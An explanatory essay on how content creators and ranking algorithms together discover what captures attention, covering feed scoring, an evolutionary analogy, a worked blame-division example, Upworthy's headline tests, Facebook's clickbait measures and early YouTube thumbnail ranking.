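# How content creators and ranking algorithms together discover what captures attention

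## How creators and ranking systems shape each other

Platforms such as YouTube, TikTok and Facebook hold far more videos, posts and articles than anyone could look through, so software selects which items each user sees and in what order. This software is a ranking system, which engineers call a recommender system and most other people call the algorithm. Creators supply the items, and they include publishers, advertisers, political parties and automated accounts as well as people who film themselves. Ranking systems favour items likely to get engagement, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, viewing time, comments and shares. Creators notice which items spread and make more like them.

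Many creators try things out, ranking software spreads some of the results, and other creators copy what succeeds. This amounts to a search for whatever holds attention, although nobody directs it. The search turns up good entertainment, but also material that viewers would not choose if they stopped to think. People disagree about whether that material comes from the software, comes from the creators, or arises only when each keeps responding to the other.

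### How a feed gets its order

Edelson, Haugen and McCoy, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compare five large platforms and find the same three stages in each feed. The software first selects candidates from everything the platform hosts. A model then scores each candidate for a particular user. Finally, the software assembles the feed mostly in order of score, adjusting it so that one account does not fill the screen and inserting advertisements.

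Most of a ranking system's effects come from how it scores posts. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Arvind Narayanan (2023) reduces scoring to one question: how did users like this one respond to posts like this one? Users count as alike mainly if they have engaged with the same things. Narayanan calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a behavioural record covering more than half a million videos.

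*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a standard way to turn that record into a score. Each user u has a list of numbers p_u, each item i has a list q_i, and the score is their inner product, s(u,i) = p_u · q_i. Suppose, with invented figures, that each list has only two numbers. A video's numbers measure how funny and how informative it is, and a viewer's measure how much they like each quality. A viewer at (0.9, 0.2) and a prank video at (0.8, 0.1) give a score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A lecture at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.27 for the same viewer, so the system ranks the prank higher. Real systems use many more numbers, without labels, and infer them from behaviour, so no engineer has to decide that viewers like pranks.

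Rankings also depend on which actions a platform scores and how it weights them. Many platforms predict how likely a viewer is to take each of several actions and add up the weighted probabilities, roughly w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share), so changing the weights changes what ranks highest. Facebook's point system worked this way, and YouTube made a similar change in 2012 when it moved from clicks to watch time (how long viewers spend on a video). In another invented example, one video has a click-through rate of 10%, meaning that a tenth of the people who see it in their feed click, and those who click watch for two minutes. A second video has a click-through rate of 4%, and those who click watch for eight minutes. The first ranks higher by clicks, but the second ranks higher by expected watch time, with 0.32 minutes per showing against 0.2.

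Companies settle for ranking by predicted engagement because they can measure engagement immediately and for every item, whereas nobody can trace a user's satisfaction months later to a single recommendation. These predictions are poor for any one viewer. According to Narayanan, users engage with under 1% of recommended items on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Across the large audiences that creators depend on, the predictions are much better, both at finding items with wide appeal and at matching niche items to the few people who want them.

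### What creators get out of it

Creators seek reach first because their income depends on it, and reach is very uneven. Narayanan cites a 2022 study in which the top fifth of an account's TikTok videos took 76% of its views. The most watched video averaged 64 times the views of the median one, compared with 40 times on YouTube. Ranking compounds small differences, and in Narayanan's illustration an item that is 10% more engaging than another may get a hundred times the reach. A slightly better opening can therefore greatly increase a creator's reach, and creators who haven't found one can post more often to improve their chances.

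YouTube shares advertising revenue with channels that pass a threshold. According to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* (2026), that threshold will double in February 2027, to 8,000 qualified watch hours or 20 million qualified views of short videos. Since August 2026 the public counter has registered a view from the first frame, but YouTube still bases payment on "engaged views". Sponsors pay separately, at prices that depend on a channel's public numbers. Platforms also sometimes give creators reach directly. According to Edelson and colleagues, TikTok has at times made sure that a creator gets a minimum number of views, to keep them posting.

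### One turn of the loop

A woodworker with a small channel decides to try a variation, opening the next video with the finished table collapsing and explaining why only at the end. The collapse is a hook, the opening seconds that a creator designs to keep people from leaving.

YouTube (2024), in a column by its creator liaison Rene Ritchie, describes the next step, exposure, as a series of widening circles. If someone watches and enjoys the video, it goes to viewers with very similar habits, then to viewers with fairly similar habits, and so on until people start clicking on other things. In the interview that PPC Land covers, Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, says instead that the system builds a fresh ranking for each viewer when they open the app, and mostly doesn't push videos out. The two accounts seem to describe the same process, first from the video's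 side and then from the viewer's. In both, the woodworker's video takes places from other people's videos.

Software automatically logs who clicked, how long they stayed and what they did next. The woodworker's dashboard shows that the average viewer stayed nine minutes instead of the usual five.

Other woodworkers see the view count and start breaking tables. They are guessing that the breaking drew the views, and they may be wrong, since viewers may have come for the walnut instead. The psychologist Donald Campbell (1975), in *On the Conflicts between Biological and Social Evolution*, called imitation of the apparently successful a "vicarious selector", a fallible stand-in for the real test.

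Finally, the ranking model retrains on the new logs. People can respond only to what they were shown, so a feed full of collapsing-furniture videos produces plenty of data on who will watch them to the end and hardly any on the videos of careful joinery they displaced. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that small distortions compound this way. The platform's engineers also run A/B tests, in which they try ranking changes on randomly chosen users and compare the results with everyone else's. This adds a second round of selection, which *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes as humans selecting among algorithms.

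By now the feed has changed in two ways that look the same from outside. Some woodworkers changed their videos, which is adaptation by creators. Others kept making the same videos and lost viewers to those who had changed, which is selection among creators. Selection would change what people see even if no one learned anything.

### What each side can do that the other cannot

A ranking system can use its record of each viewer to treat every one differently, but it cannot make videos. In *Without Miracles*, a book on Campbell's ideas, Gary Cziko illustrates this limit with a person at a locked door who has ten keys and can only try those ten, even if none fits. Cziko contrasts this with generative selection, which also builds new candidates out of old ones and is much more powerful. A ranking system with a fixed library is limited to the videos it already has, but creators who watch the results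 supply new ones for it to try.

*Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* models the same division of labour. It assumes a perfect recommender, which has full information on every cultural trait so far and its value, and recommends to each agent the best trait that the agent is ready to learn. When no suitable trait exists, the recommendation fails and the agent then tries to innovate.

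Creators have the reverse problem, because they can make anything but see mostly totals. Beaupré says that each viewer gets a different ranking, and PPC Land infers that a total combines many separate decisions and is not a single judgment of the video. YouTube splits the audience into new, casual and regular viewers, which helps a little. Even among subscribers, Beaupré puts the click-through rate at about 10% or less, so creators are always learning from the behaviour of a minority, without knowing who those viewers are or why they stayed.

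Creators and ranking algorithms together find what captures attention far better than either could alone. When a viewer watches for nine minutes, the platform logs the time and the creator's dashboard averages it with everyone else's. Neither record shows whether the viewer was glad to have watched unless the platform asks, as YouTube does in surveys of some viewers. So a method that works by wasting people's time can spread widely before anyone on either side notices.

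### How far the comparison with evolution goes

Campbell argued in 1960 that creative thought proceeds by blind variation and selective retention, and in the 1975 address he applied the scheme to whole societies. The scheme requires variation, selection, and some way to keep and copy what selection favoured. The loop between creators and ranking systems has all three. As Campbell stressed, people can also accumulate recipes that work without anybody understanding why, as when a woodworker opens a video with a collapse because everyone else does.

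For *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of the process online. Their 1,008 participants worked in 128 separate markets of black-and-white pixel drawings. Each person looked at up to twelve of the latest drawings, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 pixels and added the result to the market. The aim was to make a drawing that later participants would pick. Each market ran for 60 rounds, and in half of the markets participants could also see how often others had picked each drawing.

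Where people could see it, the drawings grew more alike and success became more unequal (a Gini coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.61 where they could not, with 0 being perfect equality). The odds that people would turn a drawing into something fundamentally new fell by about 16%, and the odds that they would enlarge an existing feature rose by about 18%.

A popularity count was enough to tilt people towards exaggeration, even without a ranking system. The effects were modest, though, and participants couldn't see how their own drawings fared. The popularity markets produced less attractive and less creative drawings for most of the experiment, but the gap then narrowed or perhaps reversed, possibly because cautious edits do less damage to a drawing that is already good.

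The comparison with evolution weakens because creators have some foresight. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, argues that Campbell never meant "random" by "blind". He measures how "sighted" an idea is as s = p × u × v, where p is the probability that the idea comes to mind straight away, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the person knew about that usefulness beforehand. In an invented example, copying last week's winning hook might have p = 0.9, u = 0.8 and v = 0.7, so s is about 0.5. An odd idea that proves just as useful, though nobody had reason to expect it to, might have p = 0.1, u = 0.8 and v = 0.1, so s is 0.008. Working creators often copy what has worked and occasionally try odd ideas. They skip most of the hopeless variants that a blind process would have to try, and they can use a trick deliberately once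 someone has explained it to them.

Creators also share theories, which have no real counterpart in biology. In a column, Ritchie advises creators to write titles that create enough curiosity for people to feel compelled to click, then use the hook to reassure them that the click was worth the risk. Such advice can spread to thousands of channels without any particular video having succeeded. Bad advice can spread the same way. Beaupré spent part of his interview arguing against the popular belief that subscribers' reactions in the first hour determine whether a video succeeds.

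Gabora (2013) objects to the whole scheme as an account of creative work. When an artist draws a series of sketches, each one changes how the artist judges the next, so the sketches never compete as members of one generation. This seems right for a creator working alone, but less so for a feed, where thousands of finished videos compete at the same moment. Campbell had already identified a version of the objection that still applies to feeds. He argued that adaptive evolution works best when the evolving thing is a small part of its environment, so that the test stays the same while the candidates vary. If each new variant changes the test, the result is closer to "runaway positive feedback". Campbell was thinking of large nations, but creators whose output retrains the model that ranks them are at least as good an example.

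### What counts as an audience weakness

Nearly everything that holds attention relies on a dependable human response, and most such content is fine. An audience weakness is a dependable response that raises engagement with content the viewer would not choose on reflection. Exploitation means gaining engagement by using such a weakness, whether or not anyone intends it.

Curiosity is a weakness only in combination with certain kinds of content. When an episode of a good series ends as a door swings open, curiosity leads the viewer to start the next one. Curiosity also keeps a viewer watching a video titled "What we found behind the door" for eight minutes, though there is nothing behind the door. Someone who knew how the series tends to pay off would choose it again, but hardly anyone who knew the room was empty would click on the video. Beaupré explains that YouTube does not treat all watch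 time as valuable because some viewers are waiting for a payoff that never comes.

It is harder to say what reflection requires. One test is to tell viewers exactly what a video contains and then ask if they would choose it. This works for the empty room, but it spoils the series. A fairer test is to ask whether they would choose stories built like this, knowing how they usually turn out. Even then, the good series can fail at one in the morning, when the viewer loves the show but would, on reflection, rather be asleep. That last episode counts under the definition. This is slightly uncomfortable, since the story is no worse for being watched late, but a definition that excluded the episode would also exclude much of what people say they regret.

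Some bad outcomes don't come from audience weaknesses in this sense. Narayanan imagines a TikTok user who dwells on an angry video, enjoying it then and regretting it later, and who swipes past a medical expert recommending a flu shot because the expert doesn't fit the stereotype of one. Dwelling on the video shows an audience weakness, but swiping past the expert doesn't, because it lowers engagement, even though the bias behind it may harm the viewer. People who love election misinformation, and would defend their taste after any amount of thought, aren't showing an audience weakness either, however bad the effects on others.

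Narayanan attributes advertisements that show earwax and toenail fungus to optimisation for clicks, which advertisers have learned to use, rather than to malice. If one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the ad system records a success but doesn't record the disgust of the other 999. Such advertisements plausibly exploit the person who clicks and only annoy everyone else.

André, Baumard and Boyer (2023), in *Cultural evolution from the producers' standpoint*, offer some theoretical support for the idea. They call cultural production selfish when the maker gains and the audience loses, and they argue that it works because audiences cannot filter information perfectly. They measure gains and losses in biological fitness rather than regret, so the parallel is only structural. But they also criticize people who call catchy culture a "virus" for overlooking who put in the effort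 to make it, and that criticism also applies to hooks.

### Candidate answers

The ranking algorithm is one candidate for blame. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) describes engagement ranking as relying on revealed preferences, the assumption that users want what they engage with. Where that assumption is wrong, a ranking system repeats the mistake continually for all its users. Edelson and colleagues add that people designed these systems to capture attention and are responsible for what the systems do.

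The fault may instead lie with creators, since no ranking system can promote a video until somebody makes it. Metzler and Garcia (2023), in *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, recount how clickbait emerged on Facebook as users and companies learned to game a ranking that rewarded clicks, likes, comments and time on the site. Gaming here means effort that raises engagement while making the content worse for the viewer.

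Narayanan argues that effects such as negativity on Twitter emerge from people and algorithms together, much as traffic emerges from drivers and roads. He rejects explanations that blame only one side, such as "People on Twitter are too negative" or "The Twitter algorithm rewards negativity". He concedes that researchers are not close to observing the feedback loops in full. De Pasquale and colleagues express a similar idea in equations, in which users, the recommender and creators each have a state that changes with the outputs of the others. Coupling is a useful word for the part of an effect that appears only when the ranking system and the creators respond to each other.

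The platforms reply that ranking only follows demand. YouTube's help page for creators includes the heading "The algorithm follows the audience". Beaupré makes the same argument with the phrase "puddles don't cause rain", saying that YouTube recommends longer videos because people watch on televisions and want longer videos.

Metzler and Garcia conclude from their review that algorithms mostly reinforce social drives that already exist. In one of their examples, most traffic to far-right videos on YouTube came from outside the platform. Demand for these videos, which were easy to supply, may explain why their audience grew until 2017. PPC Land counters Beaupré by noting that YouTube had itself rearranged the home feed to give long videos fewer slots, and that the interview included no data to separate the effect of audience demand from that of the feed's design.

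The bigger problem is that a ranking system follows what people choose from the things creators have made so far. The dispute is about whether people would make the same choices on reflection. A system that followed behaviour perfectly would also follow every choice people make out of weakness.

### An invented example of dividing the blame

An example with invented numbers shows why these answers are so hard to tell apart. A platform introduces a new ranking, creators change what they make, and regretted viewing rises from 10 minutes per user per day to 25. Suppose an experimenter could also test the new ranking with the old content, and the old ranking with the new content.

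| Regretted viewing (invented) | Old creators | New creators |
|---|---|---|
| Old ranking | 10 | 12 |
| New ranking | 14 | 25 |

The new ranking alone adds 4, and the new creators alone add 2. If the effects only added up, the last cell would be 16. It is 25, and the coupling accounts for the other 9 (25 − 14 − 12 + 10 = 9).

How much of the increase is attributed to the ranking and how much to the creators depends on which changes first. If the ranking changes first, it raises the figure from 10 to 14, and the creators then raise it to 25, so 11 is attributed to them. If the creators change first, they raise the figure from 10 to 12, and the ranking then raises it to 25, so 13 is attributed to the ranking. Both calculations are correct, but each attributes the extra 9 that comes from combining the two changes entirely to whichever side changes second.

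Averaging over the two orders attributes (4 + 13) / 2 = 8.5 minutes to the ranking and (11 + 2) / 2 = 6.5 to the creators. Game theorists call each side's average its Shapley value. The shares add up to the full rise of 15 minutes, and the method treats both sides alike. But it splits the 9 minutes that require both changes equally by convention, which is not evidence of who caused them. The shares are also a poor guide to repairs. Starting from 25 minutes, returning to the old ranking alone would cut 13, and returning to the old creators alone would cut 11. Those cuts add up to 24, more than the whole rise, because both include the 9 minutes that require both changes.

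The size of the coupling also depends on whether the two effects are added or multiplied. The ranking multiplies regretted viewing by 1.4 and the creators multiply it by 1.2, which together predict 16.8, whereas adding the effects predicts 16. This difference hardly matters if the final figure is 25, but if it were 17, the choice of method would determine whether there was any coupling worth mentioning.

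Another difficulty is that the creators probably changed because the ranking did. On that view, the platform's decision caused all 15 minutes, partly through the creators. But creators make choices, and the same ranking would have added only 4 minutes if they had all gone on as before. I don't think the table can be used to settle which view is fair, and the answer may depend on whether the platform could foresee the creators' response.

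The table shows that evidence on the two mixed cells would be worth having, but an ordinary platform experiment measures only one of them. If engineers try a new ranking on 1% of users, creators have almost no reason to change what they make, so the test compares 10 minutes with 14 and misses the other 11.

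## Upworthy's headline tests, 2013 to 2015

Upworthy, an American publisher founded in 2012 to find large audiences for "stuff that matters", wrote several headlines for each story and showed them to visitors at random. Because no ranking system decided who saw which version, the tests show what a creator can discover more or less alone. This makes them nearly the reverse of a platform's trial of a new ranking.

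Upworthy mostly repackaged things other people had made. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) describes one early success, in which the founders took a video captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" and gave it a new title, "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". The renamed video drew 17 million views.

### How a test ran

A writer found a promising video or article and drafted headlines for it, ideally many. Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023) quotes a 2012 slide deck in which Upworthy told writers to draft 25 per story, reasoning that desperation makes people think differently. The company predicted that the 24th headline would be terrible and the 25th would be "a gift from the headline gods".

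Editors kept four or five of the candidate headlines and paired each with an image to make a "package". Whenever someone opened a page on Upworthy's site, software picked one package at random and placed it among the links to other stories. The site ran only one test at a time. Editors watched impressions and clicks on a dashboard, stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough, and usually published the leading package across the site. Sometimes they went against the results, and sometimes they wrote new packages and tested again.

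Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, reconstructed this procedure from old software and interviews with staff. Upworthy never calculated in advance how many viewers a test needed. The dashboard showed a figure called "significance", but it had little to do with statistical significance. It compared a package with earlier packages on the same pages, using a formula that engineers kept changing.

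The archive covers January 2013 to April 2015 and holds 32,487 tests of 150,817 packages, with 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks. It has totals for each package but no data on individual readers or what they did after clicking. Matias and colleagues later found that 7,004 tests, run between June 2013 and January 2014, may not have been properly randomized, probably because a web cache kept serving everyone the same version for a while. According to the archive's own page, the team rechecked six published studies with their authors, and no finding materially changed.

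Upworthy ran these tests on its own site, although prompts in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) describe the readers as Facebook users. Facebook still had some influence on the tests, because many visitors arrived through links that friends had shared there. Staff told Matias and colleagues that when an article about a celebrity became popular, the celebrity's fans could make up most of that day's test audience.

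### What the winning headlines had in common

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, asked whether more negative headlines get more clicks. They registered their hypotheses and methods before they saw the main data, which covered 22,743 tests. Removing tests in which the headline never varied left 12,448 tests, with 53,699 headlines and 205 million impressions. They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary, then fitted a regression that gave each test its own baseline, so that a story's appeal could not be mistaken for the effect of the words in its headlines.

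For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click-through rate of 1.39%, so one more negative word raises it to about 1.42%, or 32 extra clicks per 100,000 viewers. Words expressing sadness raised the click-through rate, while words expressing joy or fear lowered it. Words expressing anger had no clear effect, though the team had expected both anger and fear to attract clicks.

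The software assigned headlines to readers at random, but writers chose the words in each headline. A writer who used "awful" may also have changed the headline's whole angle. The 2.3% therefore describes headlines with more negative words, and adding "awful" to a finished headline might have a different effect. In 417 of the tests, only one of the two headlines contained a question, and *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) similarly treats the result as the effect of the whole headline.

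Individual words also predict very little. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, trained a model on 5,048 pairs of headlines, each pair for the same story with the same image, to pick the winner from emotion words, pronouns, articles, length and readability. On 24,333 new pairs, the model was right 54.42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 58.3% at best, when the two headlines were far apart in clicks. Headlines did better with negative words, "I", "she" or "he", and worse with "we". Positive words made no clear difference, so Robertson and colleagues' smaller result is less well supported than their main one.

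Expert advice is not a reliable substitute for testing. Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, tested a wide range of cues recommended by earlier research and by the industry. The cues did affect clicks, but sometimes in the opposite direction to the advice. Publishers can discover these errors by testing, but will keep repeating them if they simply follow the advice.

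Upworthy was best known for the curiosity gap, a headline that withholds enough that readers have to click to learn the rest. In one test about a child choosing between cartoon figures, "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me" (typo included) had a click rate of 1.10%, while the least popular of the four versions had 0.66%. But experiments on the technique had contradicted one another. Of nine published results that Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list, three showed that it hurt, two showed that it helped, and four were unclear.

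They suspected that the answer depends on how vague the headline already is. To check, they scored each headline's concreteness by averaging published ratings of its words on a five-point scale, where "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62. They gave names of people and places a 5. The scores correlated at 0.61 with human raters' judgments, which is decent for such a crude method.

Across 8,977 tests, moderately concrete headlines performed best. More concrete headlines got more clicks in tests where the average concreteness score was below 2.58, and vaguer ones got more clicks where it was above 3.06. At the vague extreme, the model predicts a click-through rate of 0.91% for a more concrete headline and 0.86% for a vaguer one. At the concrete extreme, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the vaguer one.

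Headlines were too vague in only 8.7% of the tests and too concrete in 50.9%. So even at Upworthy, vaguer headlines would usually have drawn more clicks. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias warn that this imbalance may be specific to the audience, since people who were already on Upworthy's site may have been unusually fond of teasing headlines.

### What one test can detect

All these findings came from pooling thousands of tests. A single test reveals much less, and a standard formula shows how much less. To compare click-through rates p₁ and p₂, the number of viewers needed for each version is roughly

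n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so a test of two equally good versions would wrongly find a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. The expression in square brackets measures how much clicks vary by chance.

Telling 4% from 5% takes about 6,700 viewers per version (7.85 × 0.0859 / 0.01²). Telling 4.0% from 4.2% takes about 154,000 (7.85 × 0.0786 / 0.002²). The second gap is a fifth as wide, and because the formula divides by the square of the gap, the test needs about 23 times as many people.

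Upworthy's tests were too small to reliably detect small differences in click-through rate. *LOLA* (2024) reports an average of 3,569 impressions per version and a click-through rate of 1.52%. At that size and rate, a test could reliably detect a better version only if its rate was at least about 2.4%, some 60% higher. Detecting the effect of one negative word, a rise from 1.39% to 1.42%, would take about 2.1 million viewers per version, roughly 600 times the average. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) illustrates the same problem with digits in headlines, where separate tests for each story had too little power.

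Stopping a test when the numbers look good produces more false winners. Even with a proper significance test, an editor who checks ten times and stops at the first "significant" result will find a winner between two equally good headlines about 19% of the time, instead of the 5% expected from a single check.

The tests were still useful to Upworthy. A publisher that only wants the better of two headlines can pick the one with the higher click rate. That choice will usually be right when one headline is much better. It will often be wrong when the two are nearly equal, but then the publisher loses few clicks. Editors who choose this way can steadily improve their headlines without reliably learning why any of them worked.

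### Why copying succeeds where testing fails

Even with a built-in testing tool such as YouTube's, a small channel whose videos are shown to 1,000 people a day would need two weeks to tell a 4% click-through rate from 5%, and more than ten months to tell 4.0% from 4.2%. By then the answer may be out of date. *TEA-Time* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) grouped similar headlines from the Upworthy archive and found that a group's click-through rate typically changed by about 15% from one month to the next. The paper also tried to predict effects in later months from the results of two tests. Estimates from its more flexible method tracked the real effects closely in one case and moved in the wrong direction in the other.

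A population of creators can still find the small gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one creator in ten uses a style that gets 4.2% and the rest use one that gets 4.0%. Each creator posts to 2,000 people, compares the result with that of one other creator chosen at random, and copies whichever got more clicks. When the two styles meet, the better one comes out ahead only about 62.5% of the time, so any single comparison is poor evidence. If x is the share of creators using the better style, its expected share after one round is

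x + 0.25 × x(1 − x)

The share goes from 10% to 12% in the first round, passes half in the tenth and reaches 91% in the eighteenth. Nobody has good grounds at any point for believing that the style works. Each creator makes only one weak comparison, but the comparisons all slightly favor the style, and the effect builds up as creators copy one another.

Real creators compare posts that differ in topic, timing and luck, so the process runs more slowly and can lose a good idea by accident while it is still rare. It can also be systematically biased. If famous creators happen to use yellow lettering, it will spread whether or not it helps, because their posts win most comparisons for other reasons. Copying is good at finding small advantages, but it also spreads many features that don't help.

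### Exploitation or better description

A headline may get more clicks because it describes the story better. Most people wouldn't know what "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" is about, while the replacement at least makes clear that the video is about a child of two women. But the replacement also includes the phrase "This is What They Got", which creates curiosity by withholding the outcome. The view count can't show how much of the effect came from the better description and how much from the curiosity.

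Some of the evidence suggests that headlines won clicks by describing their stories well. Very vague headlines lost clicks, and Harvard Magazine's *Simple Headlines Are Better* (2024) reports that headlines with common, short words did better at both Upworthy and the Washington Post. Readers can more easily judge a story from a headline they understand. But the results on concreteness mostly suggest otherwise. In half of the tests, the headline that told people less about the same story tended to get more clicks. Better description doesn't easily explain that, though readers may happily accept some mystery if the story satisfies them.

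Data on what readers did after clicking would help to settle the matter, because readers who fell for a trick should leave more quickly than readers who followed a good description. The archive doesn't record how long readers stayed, and Robertson and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how readers felt.

Some of the missing evidence comes from *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014), a Facebook company announcement, which reported that clickbait posts tended to get a lot of clicks. But when Facebook asked people what they preferred, 80% of the time they chose headlines that helped them decide, before they clicked, whether to read the article. Survey answers are not quite considered judgments, and the question was about clickbait in general, not Upworthy's stories. Still, one would expect this difference between what people clicked and what they said they wanted if curiosity gaps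 often exploit an audience weakness.

### Imitation and Facebook's response

By the end of 2013, Facebook users were sharing Upworthy's articles more often than those of all the mainstream US media combined, according to Matias and colleagues. *Click it or Leave it* (2026) describes how the "you'll-never-guess-what-happened-next" headline spread from viral sites like Upworthy to mainstream outlets. Headline testing spread too, and *Examining the Role of Clickbait Headlines to Engage Readers* (2019) describes how Chartbeat, an analytics firm, tested 10,000 headlines from more than 100 websites and found that some familiar tricks worked better than others.

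Established newsrooms seem to have adopted the style selectively. *How-to Present News on Social Media* (2020) compared outlets' headlines with the tweets that promoted them. Established outlets turned plain headlines into clickbait tweets 25.4% of the time, about as often as online-only outlets (26.1%). But established outlets put fewer clickbait headlines on their articles, and they toned down about a quarter of those for Twitter, which online-only outlets rarely did.

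In March 2015 Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologised, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". But Upworthy could not have done this alone. El-Arini and Tang explain that Facebook showed clickbait posts to more people and placed them higher because they got so many clicks. Upworthy's writers found the headlines without any help from a ranking system, and on its own site a better headline brought a few extra clicks per thousand visitors. Facebook's ranking made the same headline bring in far more, which gave Upworthy a reason to draft 25 of them and everyone else a reason to copy the technique. Its scale therefore looks mostly like the result of coupling between creators and the ranking algorithm, though nobody can measure how much each contributed because the archive doesn't record how each headline did on Facebook.

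In August 2014, Facebook took its first measure against clickbait. It began ranking links lower if people clicked and came straight back, or if many people clicked but few liked, commented on or shared them. Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) wrote in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* that this had helped but that publishers still relied on clickbait. According to Reuters' *Facebook's News Feed to show fewer 'clickbait' headlines* (2016), the company was receiving thousands of complaints about clickbait a day.

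So Facebook turned to the headlines themselves. Its staff labelled as clickbait tens of thousands of headlines that withheld information needed to understand the story or exaggerated it misleadingly. Software then identified phrases that were common in those headlines and rare elsewhere, much as a spam filter does. If a page or website kept posting such headlines, Facebook ranked its links lower until it stopped posting them. Nieman Lab reported that Facebook began to target individual posts as well in 2017.

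Filtering out certain phrases gives publishers a reason to find new phrases for the same tease. The time readers spend on a page is harder to fake, but ranking by it still rewards articles that delay their payoff. Fortune (2016) asked whether Facebook should go by what people do or by what they say they want. Facebook was by then trying to do both. Its ranking still rewarded clicks, but with a growing list of exceptions.

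### Readers tire of a technique

Readers were becoming less likely to click Upworthy's headlines before the 2016 filter. Robertson and colleagues included the site's age in their regression and found a coefficient of −0.309, so the odds of a click were about 27% lower for a headline that appeared one standard deviation later in Upworthy's history. A one-standard-deviation increase in negative words changed the odds by 1.5%. The researchers suggest that the style worked best while it was new to readers. Nieman Lab reported that the effects of positive and negative words faded, but the site-age coefficient shows only that clicks fell overall.

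The decline might have other causes. Upworthy redesigned its pages, its audience changed, and Facebook's measure of August 2014 may have altered who visited. But wear-out is plausible, particularly for curiosity-gap headlines. A reader who clicks on a promise of astonishment and finds an ordinary video learns to discount the next promise from any publisher, so each imitator makes the technique less effective for the rest. A publisher that holds back to keep its readers' trust gains little if a hundred others are making them suspicious.

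Any one trick works for only a limited time because audiences tire of it. The search continues because that fatigue makes the next unfamiliar trick more valuable.

### Two decades of headlines

If publishers kept using the headline features that got clicks, those features should have become more common in headlines generally. In *The evolution of online news headlines*, Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) looked for this trend in about 40 million headlines from English-language outlets around the world. They report that many, though not all, of the features earlier research had linked to online success became more common over two decades. Headlines grew longer and more negative in different countries, across the political spectrum, and at both high- and low-quality outlets.

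Length and negativity both raised clicks at Upworthy, which is consistent with the idea that click counts shaped headlines. But websites also removed the limit that narrow print columns had put on headline length, so headlines would probably have grown longer even if nobody had counted clicks. The Max Planck Society's *Journalism*, a summary of the study, lists cheaper production, a general change in style and stronger competition as possible reasons.

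Trends in the emotions that news headlines express match Upworthy's results less well. Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022), in *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, used language models to label 23 million headlines from 47 outlets popular in the United States. Between 2000 and 2019, the proportions expressing anger, fear, disgust and sadness grew, and the proportion of neutral headlines shrank. But in Upworthy's tests, fear reduced clicks and anger had no clear effect. If publishers had been selecting headlines purely for clicks, fearful headlines should have become rarer.

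Sharing may account for the difference. Robertson and colleagues point out that clicking is private while sharing is public, and that earlier studies had linked anger and fear to sharing. A publisher that depends on Facebook needs both clicks and shares, so a headline that gets slightly fewer clicks may still be the better choice if people share it more. The news itself may also have become more frightening, or editors' tastes may have changed. Rozado and colleagues' series starts in 2000, four years before Facebook existed and twelve before Upworthy, so neither company can have started the trend.

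## YouTube thumbnails, titles and the first minute

A YouTube video's title and thumbnail (the still image people see before opening it) are meant to attract clicks, as Upworthy's headlines were. On YouTube, though, the ranking system decides who sees them. YouTube has changed its ranking criteria several times, so a thumbnail that earned its maker a living one month could earn almost nothing the next.

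### Ranking by clicks

Suggestive thumbnails were a known trick by 2008. Tubefilter's *Thumbnails are No Longer Designed for Breasts* (2008) described whole YouTube careers based on cleavage, and said that the most viewed episodes of an ordinary web series were the ones with the most lascivious image. At the time, YouTube offered each uploader three stills, from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the video, so anyone who knew this could put the frame they wanted at the halfway mark. That December, YouTube started picking the stills by algorithm instead and began to demote suggestive videos on its "Most Viewed" pages. Some creators objected that they needed to choose their own images to keep their channels visually consistent.

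Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, when the team cared most about views. They trained the recommender to maximize clicks, and views shot up. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), Goodrow recalls how the engineers came to distrust this growth. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight would click on a thumbnail showing a knockout and find a man in his living room talking about the punch. The viewer would leave and try another video, and the system counted each failed attempt as a view.

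Misleading thumbnails increased views, which YouTube was trying to raise. If three in four thumbnails are fake and viewers can't tell which, a persistent viewer needs four clicks on average to find the video they want. YouTube records four views where accurate thumbnails would have produced one.

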